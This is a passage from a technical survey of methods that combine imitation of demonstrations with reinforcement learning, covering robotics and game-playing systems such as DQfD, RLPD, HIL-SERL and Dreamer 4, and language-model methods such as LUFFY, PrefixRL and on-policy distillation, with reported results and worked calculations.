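A small network may be unable to reproduce an expert's behaviour, however many demonstrations it sees. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a learner can sometimes avoid this problem by using value functions, even if it never observes a reward. If an expert chooses between two equally good routes by some complicated habit, a clone has to learn the habit, while a value function only has to be high for both routes, which may be much simpler to learn.

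The OVI algorithm acts in the environment and asks the expert which action to take in the states it reaches, as DAgger does. It then searches a set of candidate value functions for the one that gives the expert's actions the largest advantage over its own, and shifts its policy towards actions with high values under this function. It repeats these steps many times. If the set includes the expert's true value function, a policy that does almost as well as the expert under every candidate must also do almost as well in reality.

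Viano and colleagues prove that a fixed set of demonstrations isn't enough for this. Suppose two actions have equal value under the expert's policy, but the expert always takes the first. A learner that chooses by value alone will take the second action half the time and may reach a state that the expert never visited, where the demonstrations don't show what to do. In one such example, the learner's expected return stays at least 0.25 below the expert's, even with unlimited demonstrations. OVI can query the expert when it reaches such a state.

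In four simulated control tasks, the expert's network had two layers of 64 neurons, and the learners' layers had between 2 and 64. Cloning and DAgger did well at full size but got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still performed well with two neurons per layer. In a separate artificial task, OVI came to match the expert's return without behaving any more like the expert. But OVI needs the expert throughout training, and because it uses no rewards, it can't detect where the expert was wrong.

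## How do game-playing systems and robots learn from recorded human behaviour?

A learner that can act for itself can both copy a person and learn from rewards. Many game-playing systems and robots start from recorded human behaviour and then practise, so that their own experience corrects wrong value estimates. These systems differ mainly in how long they give the person's choices special treatment. Some recordings lack the actions or the rewards, which the system has to fill in before it can learn from the recording.

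### Ranking the human's action first

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) combined copying a human player with learning from rewards on 42 Atari games. A person played each game between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. The method, DQfD, first trains a network on these recordings alone, for 750,000 updates. The network then plays the game and learns from both its own steps and the human's. DQfD eventually replaces the network's older steps with new ones, but it keeps all of the human's steps.

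Training minimises the sum of four terms:

(one-step error)² + (ten-step error)² + margin loss + 0.00001 × (size of the weights)²

The two errors come from Q-learning. One uses a single recorded reward before relying on an estimate, and the other uses ten. Using ten spreads the value of a success to earlier steps in the recording more quickly. The penalty on large weights makes the network less likely to memorise such a small dataset.

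The margin loss applies only to the human's steps:

maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_H)

Here a_H is the action the human took, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. In the earlier example of X and M, suppose the human left M by the exit worth 10, while the network gives an exit that nobody tried a value of 20. The margin loss is then 20.8 − 10 = 10.8. Training reduces this loss by lowering the 20 and raising the 10, until the network's value for every other action is at least 0.8 below its value for the human's action.

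Without the margin loss, Q-learning would spread the value of 20 to earlier states, as it does in offline learning. With only the margin loss, the network would rank the actions within each state, but its values wouldn't be consistent from one state to the next, so Q-learning couldn't build on them during practice.

Hester and colleagues also changed the rewards to match what the human was trying to achieve. Earlier programs had counted every reward above 1 as 1, so in the game Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points earned the same reward as one worth 10. DQfD adds one to the points and takes the natural logarithm, which gives rewards of about 10.1 and 2.4 for these two actions.

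In 41 of the 42 games, DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than a similar program without demonstrations, which needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the human's worst run in 29 games and the best run in 14. A clone of the human did worse than the human in every game. However, some of the 14 wins are weak evidence for the value of demonstrations, because in games such as Pong and Breakout the program without them already played much better than this particular human. The demonstrations made a clearer difference in Pitfall, where rewards are very rare and penalties common. DQfD was the first program to achieve a positive score there.

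### Why later methods dropped the margin

The margin loss applies to the demonstrated steps throughout training, so it keeps pushing the program to rate the human's action highest in those states, even if the program has found a better one. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) argue that methods that keep a learner close to its demonstrations generally need good demonstrations and may improve on them only a little. Their own method, RLPD, takes half of each training batch from the recordings and half from the program's own experience, and applies the same off-policy update to both. It has no imitation term and no separate training on the recordings.

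The equal split matters because people usually supply far less data than the program does. If a person contributes 2,000 steps and the program has collected 100,000, choosing steps at random would fill only about 2% of each batch with human data, whereas RLPD keeps the share at 50%. Ball and colleagues found that other proportions also worked, but an equal split gave the best balance of speed, stability and final performance.

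Hester and colleagues tested two methods that mixed human and program data without an imitation term, and both did much worse than DQfD. Ball and colleagues got poor results when they added recordings to a standard algorithm, because some value estimates grew out of control. DQfD's margin loss prevents this by ranking untried actions below the human's. RLPD instead uses layer normalisation, so that no estimate can exceed a limit set by the weights of the network's last layer, even for untried actions. An estimate below that limit may still be too high, but the program can discover this by trying the action.

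One test used only 22 human demonstrations with a simulated robotic hand, taken from a dataset of 500 trajectories. RLPD still did better than earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. RLPD also updates its networks several times for each new step and averages over ten value networks, to learn more from scarce data. On the six ant mazes, it reached the goal reliably after less than a third of the practice earlier methods used. Ball and colleagues tested RLPD on simulated movement and manipulation, not Atari games, so a margin might still help in games like Pitfall.

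### Human takeovers on real robots

RLPD suits robots because it learns efficiently from practice, which is hard to collect on a robot. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, adopted RLPD for this efficiency and because it can start from earlier data and keep improving. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) added human corrections to SERL in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* and called the result HIL-SERL.

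To train the robot on a task, an operator first records about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network trained to tell them apart then gives the robot a reward when the task is complete. Next, the operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. The robot starts to practise while the operator watches, taking over with a hand-held controller when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something irreversible. The system keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the robot's experience. The operator's corrections go into both stores, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, as in RLPD.

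Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the policy performs badly and the program copies the corrections. Both methods had the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per run, HG-DAgger | Time per run, HIL-SERL |
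|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel, two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on each of the twelve single tasks, while the imitation methods averaged 49.7%. For two tasks with movements too fast for practical takeovers, the comparison was with a plain clone. One task was to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The clone succeeded in 8% of trials after 50 demonstrations, while HIL-SERL succeeded in all of them after 30 demonstrations and 75 minutes of training.

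The robot also became faster than its teacher's data would suggest, because its training gave later rewards less weight, whereas cloning does not reward speed. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 for finishing is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100.

Imitation's low scores here don't come only from choosing one action at a time, which can make cloned policies weak baselines for human data. Diffusion Policy, an imitation method that plans several actions at a time, inserted the memory card in only 27% of trials when trained on 200 demonstrations.

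Takeovers mattered as much as demonstrations on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the same reinforcement learning method inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never fitted the dashboard panel. With no human data, it failed completely on all three tasks in this comparison. Luo and colleagues still warn operators against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, because these can make the value estimates too high.

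HIL-SERL learns a separate policy for each task, and an operator has to be present for much of the training. Researchers have continued to modify it. *ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the value estimates around the human's corrective actions and compares the result with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, with 20 demonstrations each. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises such systems because they use reinforcement learning for the entire task and don't explicitly handle changes in what the cameras see.

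### Corrections for a general-purpose robot model

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained one, π\*0.6, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (*π\*0.6*, 2025) then improved it with RECAP, a method that combines practice, human takeovers and rewards.

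People label each practice run as a success or a failure. A second network learns to predict, from any moment in a run, how much longer the robot will need to succeed, with a large penalty for failure. It learns from how the recorded runs ended, without bootstrapping. It therefore estimates the average result across all the sources of data, including human demonstrators and older versions of the policy, rather than the result of the best possible behaviour. Amin and colleagues accept that an off-policy estimate could in principle be better, but found this one simple and very reliable.

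Changes in the network's prediction show which actions helped. Suppose it predicts that the robot needs another 60 seconds, and two seconds later it predicts 55. The prediction fell by five seconds when only two had passed, so the advantage of the robot's actions is +3. If the robot had dropped the cup and the prediction had risen to 80, the advantage would have been −22.

RECAP labels each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. The policy then learns to predict the recorded action from the images, the instruction and this label. When the robot works on its own, the policy always receives the positive label. RECAP also learns from poor actions, as examples of what the negative label means, whereas methods such as AWAC give them very little weight.

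RECAP makes an exception for the human operator's corrections, which it always marks as positive, whatever the value network predicts. This assumes that experts always correct the robot well, and it gives the human's choice a special status, as DQfD does. Amin and colleagues see limits to corrections, because taking over interrupts the task, the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and a takeover can't easily teach the robot to work faster. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on practice for the rest.

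In tests on long household and factory tasks, the robot had 200 seconds to make a double espresso on a professional machine, 500 seconds to fold a button-up shirt, and 600 seconds to assemble, label and stack a cardboard box. On the espresso and the shirts, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and cut the failure rate by more than half. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. One round of practice and retraining was often enough for a large improvement. Each round retrains the original model, rather than the latest version, on all the data collected so far to keep the policy from drifting.

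Other researchers also use takeovers to fine-tune vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* describes several such systems, including HAPO, which uses human interventions to steer a model away from unsatisfactory movements.

### Which ingredients matter?

These systems differ in so many ways that their results don't show which parts are responsible for their success. Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026), in *Rainbow-DemoRL*, therefore tested the main ingredients separately and in combination, on simulated robot arms that had to pick up, push or stack cubes. They sorted the ways of using demonstrations into three groups:

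- The program can reuse the recorded steps during practice, either by mixing them half and half with its own, as in RLPD, or by adding a cloning term to its objective.
- It can train a policy or a value network on the recordings and start practising from there.
- It can consult a cloned policy while it practises, for example by taking whichever of the two suggested actions has the higher estimated value.

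Mixing in the recorded steps helped more than any other single ingredient. The best combination also started with a cloned policy and an untrained value network. Starting with a value network from a pessimistic offline method such as CQL often slowed learning, because the program had to spend part of its practice correcting the low estimates.

On harder tasks, mixing in the recorded steps helped relatively less, while the cloning term and some versions of offline value training helped more. An explicit preference for the demonstrator's actions, like the one in DQfD, may therefore still be useful on hard tasks.

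Bhatt and colleagues took their demonstrations from a trained program rather than from people. They used 5,000 to 10,000 runs per task and kept only those with at least 90% of the program's best return. Robotics laboratories that rely on people have far fewer demonstrations, and the quality often varies more. The simulation also rewarded partial progress, which makes practice easier than a single reward at the end does. The methods could rank differently with 20 human demonstrations and a reward only for success.

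### Recordings without actions

The internet contains a huge number of videos of people doing things, but a video doesn't show which keys or controls they used. Without a record of these actions, a program can't clone the behaviour or learn the values of particular actions.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) filled in the actions missing from videos of Minecraft. They first recorded a small amount of play along with the players' keyboard and mouse inputs, then used these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers an action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. If the view swings to the left, the player probably moved the mouse to the left, whatever their goal. The method can't recover actions with no visible effect, such as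 walking against a wall, but these are often unimportant.

The paid players contributed about 2,500 hours, and the inverse dynamics model labelled another 270,000 hours of online video. Baker and colleagues then cloned the labelled behaviour. After 194,000 hours of practice with rewards, the resulting program could collect diamonds and make diamond pickaxes, which takes thousands of correct actions in a row. They report that reinforcement learning from scratch couldn't learn such tasks. Practice worked after cloning because the program already behaved enough like a player to come across rewards.

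A later comparison suggests that the labelled videos were much less useful per hour than recordings with real actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a clone on only the relevant parts of the paid players' 2,500 hours of recordings. Their clone made a wooden pickaxe in 34% of its games, while the best clone from VPT, which learned from about a hundred times as much video, never did in this test. VPT's clone was better at the first step, collecting a log, which it did in 84% of games, against 71% for the newer clone. The newer clone also used a more modern design, so the quality of the labels explains at most part of the difference.

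### Recordings without rewards

A log of a robot's past activity often contains actions but no rewards. Some runs may be good, some may be failures, and some may belong to a different task. Offline reinforcement learning could use all of them if they were labelled with rewards.

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, learned the reward by comparing a few good demonstrations with everything else. Their method is called ORIL. A network R(s) learns to give states from the demonstrations a score near 1 and states from the unlabelled runs a score near 0, by minimising

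average of −log R(s) over demonstrations + average of −log(1 − R(s)) over unlabelled runs

ORIL then uses R(s) as the reward for every recorded step and trains a policy with Critic Regularized Regression, which copies only the actions with a positive estimated advantage.

The objective is flawed because some unlabelled runs are also successful, and a network that fits the data perfectly gives them a reward of 0, just like the failures. ORIL corrects for this with *positive-unlabelled learning*. Suppose a quarter of the unlabelled states show success. ORIL estimates how much they add to the second average by computing the same average on the demonstrations and taking a quarter of it. Subtracting this amount leaves an estimate for the failures alone. Żołna and colleagues also trained the reward network on only half of the unlabelled runs, so that it couldn't memorise all the runs it would later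 score.

The reward network can also learn irrelevant differences, such as a change of lighting between the demonstrations and the other runs. One variant of ORIL prevents the network from using the first ten frames to distinguish the two groups, since no run has achieved anything by then.

The tests used existing datasets of 8,000 runs per task with a simulated robot arm. About a quarter of the runs succeeded, and between 161 and 298 of these served as demonstrations. The table shows average returns on two tasks, out of a maximum of 400.

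| Method | Slide a block | Stack a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Cloning all runs | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| ORIL | 214 | 257 |
| Same learner with the true rewards | 312 | 300 |

Across the four robot arm tasks, ORIL's returns were 20% to 100% higher than cloning's. The learned reward was still worse than the true one, especially for the sliding task.

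ORIL also worked better with bad data. When Żołna and colleagues doubled the dataset for a simulated walking robot by adding only poor runs, the score for cloning all the data fell from 396 to 248, while ORIL's stayed at about 830. On a harder running task, however, ORIL's score fell by 27%.

A reward of this kind measures similarity to the demonstrations, so a good solution that looks different from the demonstrator's may receive little reward. HIL-SERL's reward network has less of this problem because people record examples of both success and failure for it. People can also supply missing rewards by comparing pieces of behaviour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used DQfD but replaced the game's score with a reward learned from such comparisons.

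### Practising inside a learned model

Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer 4 learns from recordings how Minecraft responds to actions, then practises in the simulation it has learned. It never plays the real game during training. The recordings cover 2,541 hours of play by people hired for VPT, and include their actions and a log of events such as "mined iron ore".

Training has three phases:

1. A *world model* learns to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions.
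2. The system learns to clone the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as collecting logs or making a stone pickaxe. It also learns to predict when a task is complete, which serves as the reward.
3. The program practises. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses actions, the world model generates the frames that would follow, and the reward network scores them. The policy then makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones. A penalty keeps it close to the cloned policy.

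In the third phase, the program can try actions that no player took at that moment. The risk of extrapolation error therefore moves from the value estimates to the world model, which may predict a success that wouldn't happen in the real game. To guard against this, Hafner and colleagues withheld the current task from the world model, which might otherwise learn that players who look for iron usually find it, and predict iron whatever the program does. They also trained the world model on a random sample of play, because training it on the successful stretches used for cloning would make its predictions too optimistic.

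In a test of the world model, a person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the contents of the player's inventory sometimes blur or change.

The world model can also learn from video without recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave it the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had all of them. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game for which it had video but no actions. These tests measured the quality of the predicted images, not how well the program played, and the program that tried to get diamonds had all the recorded actions.

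Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with three clones trained on the same recordings of human play. One started from an untrained network and another from Gemma 3, a general model already trained on images and text. The third was Dreamer 4 before it began to practise. Each program played 1,000 games of 60 minutes, and the table shows the percentage of games in which it obtained each item.

| Program | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
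|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, untrained network | 97.3 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Clone, Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Clone, world model | 99.6 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, after practice | 99.1 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Learning to predict the game raised the clone's success rate with the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9% before any practice, even though the clone still only copied the players. Practice then raised the success rate to 29.0%. It made almost no difference to the early items, which the clone already obtained nearly every time, but helped more with the later ones. Practice also cut the average time to make an iron pickaxe in successful games from 17 minutes to 13.

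The program found a diamond in only seven of 1,000 games, while experienced human players need about 20 minutes on average to find one. It learned from the recordings how to carry out each task, but it didn't have to work out the order. During the tests, it followed a fixed list of tasks, from collecting ten logs to making an iron pickaxe and then looking for diamonds.

A program can learn to find diamonds without human data if it can practise enough in the real game. Dreamer 3, an earlier system described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned from scratch, and every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. However, it had simpler commands for crafting tools and could read its inventory directly. A physical robot can't safely make mistakes for 1,400 hours, so Hafner and colleagues wanted a method that learns from recordings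 alone.

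## How do language models learn from solutions written by others?

Like robots, language models can learn both from others' examples and from practice. The examples are usually worked solutions by people or stronger models. When models practise, they write their own solutions and receive a reward for each correct answer. Combining the two methods is hard because a stronger model's solution often contains text that the learner would almost never write.

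### Text as a series of actions

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a Markov decision process in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The reward is usually zero until the end, when a program may check the answer, and the discount γ is usually 1.

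*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to assign high probability to each token of a written solution. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues analysed. But a mathematical question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and the model needs to produce only one. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that choosing the policy most likely to have written the demonstrations can fail on new questions, even when there are few candidate rules for what makes an answer correct. Their method instead uses the demonstrations as evidence about which rule is right, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules.

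### Why a model's own attempts may not be enough

If a program can check the answers, a model can learn from its own attempts. In a common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model attempts each question several times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

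Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage, A, is positive and less likely if A is negative. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

If all eight attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt will fail all eight times in 99.2% of groups. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on problems that a model almost never solves even in 512 attempts, where it can use a lot of computing time without making progress.

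*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. When researchers allowed many attempts per problem, some original models solved more problems than their trained versions. A solution from outside can give the model a correct example to learn from when its own attempts all fail.

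### Mixing in another model's solutions

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce LUFFY, a method that puts seven of the learner's own attempts in the same group as one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. In their experiments, they did not divide by the standard deviation, so each solution's advantage was its reward minus the group's average.

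If all seven of the learner's attempts fail, the average is 1/8. The imported solution then has an advantage of 0.875, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. If four of the seven succeed, the imported solution has an advantage of 0.375, the same as each of the learner's own successes. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The imported solution therefore matters most where the learner can't solve the problem, and its influence shrinks as the learner improves.

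Because another policy wrote the imported solution, LUFFY multiplies the advantage by a weight w for each token. This weight would normally be the importance ratio, which is the learner's probability for the token divided by the teacher's, but Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probability to 1, so w is the learner's probability. If the teacher chose a token with probability 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.1, the importance ratio is 0.2 but w is 0.1. Setting the denominator to 1 lets them use existing datasets without calculating the teacher's probabilities, and avoids problems when the two models divide text into tokens differently.

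Using w directly would mostly reinforce what the learner would have written anyway. A network gives each token a raw score before it produces probabilities, and training changes an imported token's score in proportion to w(1 − w). This is 0.0099 when w = 0.01 and 0.09 when w = 0.9. In tests, this version improved quickly but then levelled off and ended up no better than training on the learner's own attempts.

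LUFFY therefore replaces w with

f(w) = w / (w + γ)

where γ = 0.1 is a constant unrelated to the discount. The slope of this function, γ/(w + γ)², multiplies the push on the score. It is about 8.3 at w = 0.01 and 0.1 at w = 0.9, so the two pushes become 0.082 and 0.009. The likely token used to count nine times as much as the unlikely one, and now the unlikely one counts nine times as much. The slope never exceeds 10, however, so a token that the learner considers almost impossible still has little effect.

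The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, on six mathematics tests and three tests of other knowledge and reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its own attempts | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

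On mathematics tests, LUFFY scored 4.6 points higher than training on the model's own attempts and 1.9 points higher than a two-stage method, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On the other tests, it scored only slightly higher than training on the model's own attempts, but 13 points higher than the two-stage method. It also used about 40% less computing time than the two-stage method. The gain of 6.4 points that Yan and colleagues emphasise is over earlier published models, which used different training data.

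LUFFY made the clearest difference on problems that were too hard for the learner. When a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on a difficult set of problems using only its own attempts, its rewards fell to zero, but with LUFFY they rose steadily.

### Should unfamiliar tokens count more or less?

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, treat unlikely tokens in almost the opposite way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its accuracy first fell, then rose above its original level, then declined slightly. They attribute the first fall to the training disrupting the model's established way of writing answers.

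Their method, CHORD, combines copying and practice in one objective:

(1 − μ) × reinforcement learning loss + μ × fine-tuning loss

One version lowers μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps. The other keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies each imported token's fine-tuning loss by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's probability for that token. This gives little weight to tokens the learner considers very likely or very unlikely. The gradient on a token's logit is about 13 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01, whereas in LUFFY it is slightly smaller at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.01.

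This second version scored 62.5 on AMC, a set of competition problems, compared with 58.4 for the best fine-tuned model after reinforcement learning, 52.8 for LUFFY, and 52.1 for reinforcement learning alone. LUFFY's lower score probably isn't due to its having fewer training problems here than in its original tests, because Zhang and colleagues cite a score of 50.9 for it with the larger training set.

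The starting model may matter more. LUFFY's main experiments used a base model that had not been trained to answer as an assistant, so it had less of an established style to disrupt. A token that is unlikely under the learner may be part of a reasoning step the learner lacks or just a phrase the teacher tends to use, and the probability alone doesn't show which.

Answer length shows how much style a learner can pick up from another model's solutions. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics solutions averaged 6,132 tokens, while the learner's averaged 659 before training. After training, answers averaged 6,081 tokens for the CHORD version with a falling μ and 2,444 for the version with token weights. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average to 1,423, so the longer answers partly reflect what works in mathematics, not just imitation.

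### Letting the learner do the writing

Other methods avoid training on the teacher's exact words. Setlur and colleagues' method, PrefixRL, gives the learner the beginning of a correct solution and trains it only on the rest, which it writes itself. This is easy with text because a model can continue from any point, whereas starting a robot in the middle of a task is harder.

Suppose a solution requires 20 correct choices, each between two equally likely options. The learner will get them all right about once in a million attempts. If it is given the first 19 choices, it will succeed half the time. Once it has learned the last choice, it can learn the one before it, and so on back to the beginning. In practice, PrefixRL trains on solution beginnings of several lengths together with the original problems.

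On hard problems, PrefixRL reached the same training reward twice as fast as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even counting the compute used to find the solutions. Its final reward was about three times as high. The learner also got better at solving problems from scratch, even when every training problem came with the beginning of a solution. It could learn to reject a poor strategy in the given text because training never rewarded it for writing that text. Most of the solutions were rare successes of the learner's original model, so the main tests involved no stronger teacher. The method also worked when a Llama model used beginnings written by a Qwen model.

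In RePO (Xia, Yang et al., 2026), the learner reads an outside solution and rewrites it in its own words. If too many of the learner's own attempts at a problem fail, the rewritten solution replaces the worst attempt. The rewrite is closer than the outside solution to what the learner would normally produce, but it is still somewhat off-policy because the learner could see the outside solution while writing, and won't be able to in a test.

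Xia and colleagues compared RePO with LUFFY on 18,000 harder problems from the dataset LUFFY had used. On MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, the model scored 43.6 before training, 78.2 after training with RePO and 0 after training with LUFFY. The same model had scored 87.6 after LUFFY training in the original LUFFY experiments, so LUFFY can work well but may be unstable on some data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, applied a similar idea to programs that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their expert was a system of several cooperating models, and the learner couldn't perform some of the expert's actions, so they turned each of 115 successful expert runs into a written plan for the learner to carry out. The learner succeeded with 88 of these plans. During training, a successful plan-guided run enters the group only if all eight of the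 learner's own attempts fail, and the learner's later successes replace it. The success rate rose from 22.9% to 32.1% overall, and from 5.7% to 10.3% on tasks kept out of training.

PICO, from *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026), uses the expert's solution to guide which tokens the learner chooses as it writes, but keeps the result close to what the learner might have written unaided.

### Two kinds of distillation

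In *off-policy distillation*, the student learns to predict text written by the teacher. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text, and the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at every point in it. This resembles DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. The student receives feedback on every token, even if its final answer is wrong, so it doesn't stall on hard problems as GRPO does. But the teacher has to run throughout training, whereas off-policy distillation can reuse text the teacher has already written.

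On-policy distillation is now used to train large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes first training separate specialist models with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then combining their skills in one model through on-policy distillation. This distillation replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning used for the previous version. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the model had more than ten teachers.

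Distillation also needs a measure of how far the student's probabilities S are from the teacher's T. The usual choice is one of the two directions of the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, added up over all possible next tokens:

forward: Σ T ln(T/S)

reverse: Σ S ln(S/T)

Suppose the teacher gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. The forward divergence is larger because it heavily penalises a student for giving very low probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. The reverse divergence mainly penalises a student for favouring tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, so the penalty is smaller when the student keeps to one acceptable token.

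Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, told a teacher model to reason in Spanish to test whether the student would pick up an incidental habit. A student trained on its own text with the reverse divergence mostly kept to English. With the other three combinations of text source and divergence, students switched almost completely to Spanish. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that a teacher told to use Spanish still assigns high probability to English after an English beginning, so the student could satisfy the reverse objective without changing language.

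The two directions also combine several teachers differently. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the forward divergence leads to an ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, and the reverse to a geometric average, which multiplies them, takes a root and rescales the results to sum to one. If there are two possible tokens, and one teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.99 while an uninformed teacher gives each token 0.5, the ordinary average for the right token is 0.75 and the geometric one is 0.91, which is closer to the first teacher's probability. But if one teacher gives the right token 0.9 and the other gives it 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45 and the geometric one only 0.09. A single confidently wrong teacher can therefore do much more damage with the reverse divergence.

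### What makes a model forget?

Training on new material can make a model worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. When Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model on financial questions, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition fell from 75.1 to 41.7. With RePO, it fell only to 69.2, and the model also did better on the financial tests.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even when both teach the new task equally well. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's probabilities on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model that learns from its own text tends to find a solution close to its original policy. But the two methods also differ in their feedback and objective, so the comparison doesn't show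 how much of the difference in forgetting depends on who wrote the text.

Piskorz and colleagues varied whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text, and kept the rest of the training the same. They distilled teachers with 8 billion weights into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, whoever wrote the text. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

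Training on the student's own text did raise accuracy by 10% to 15% on a harder version of the arithmetic task, but this advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. The largest students had only 1.5 billion weights, and most of the solutions were short, so the source of the text may matter more for larger models and longer reasoning.

The teacher's own training matters too. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on mathematics, one by fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. Each then served as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model in on-policy distillation. The table shows the change in average scores, in percentage points, for Qwen3-8B.

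| Training | Mathematics | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from the fine-tuned copy | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Distillation from the reinforcement learning copy | +14.2 | +0.8 |

Both students learned from text they had written themselves, but the one with the fine-tuned teacher still forgot more than its teacher had. On-policy text therefore doesn't keep a student from forgetting when its teacher has forgotten things.

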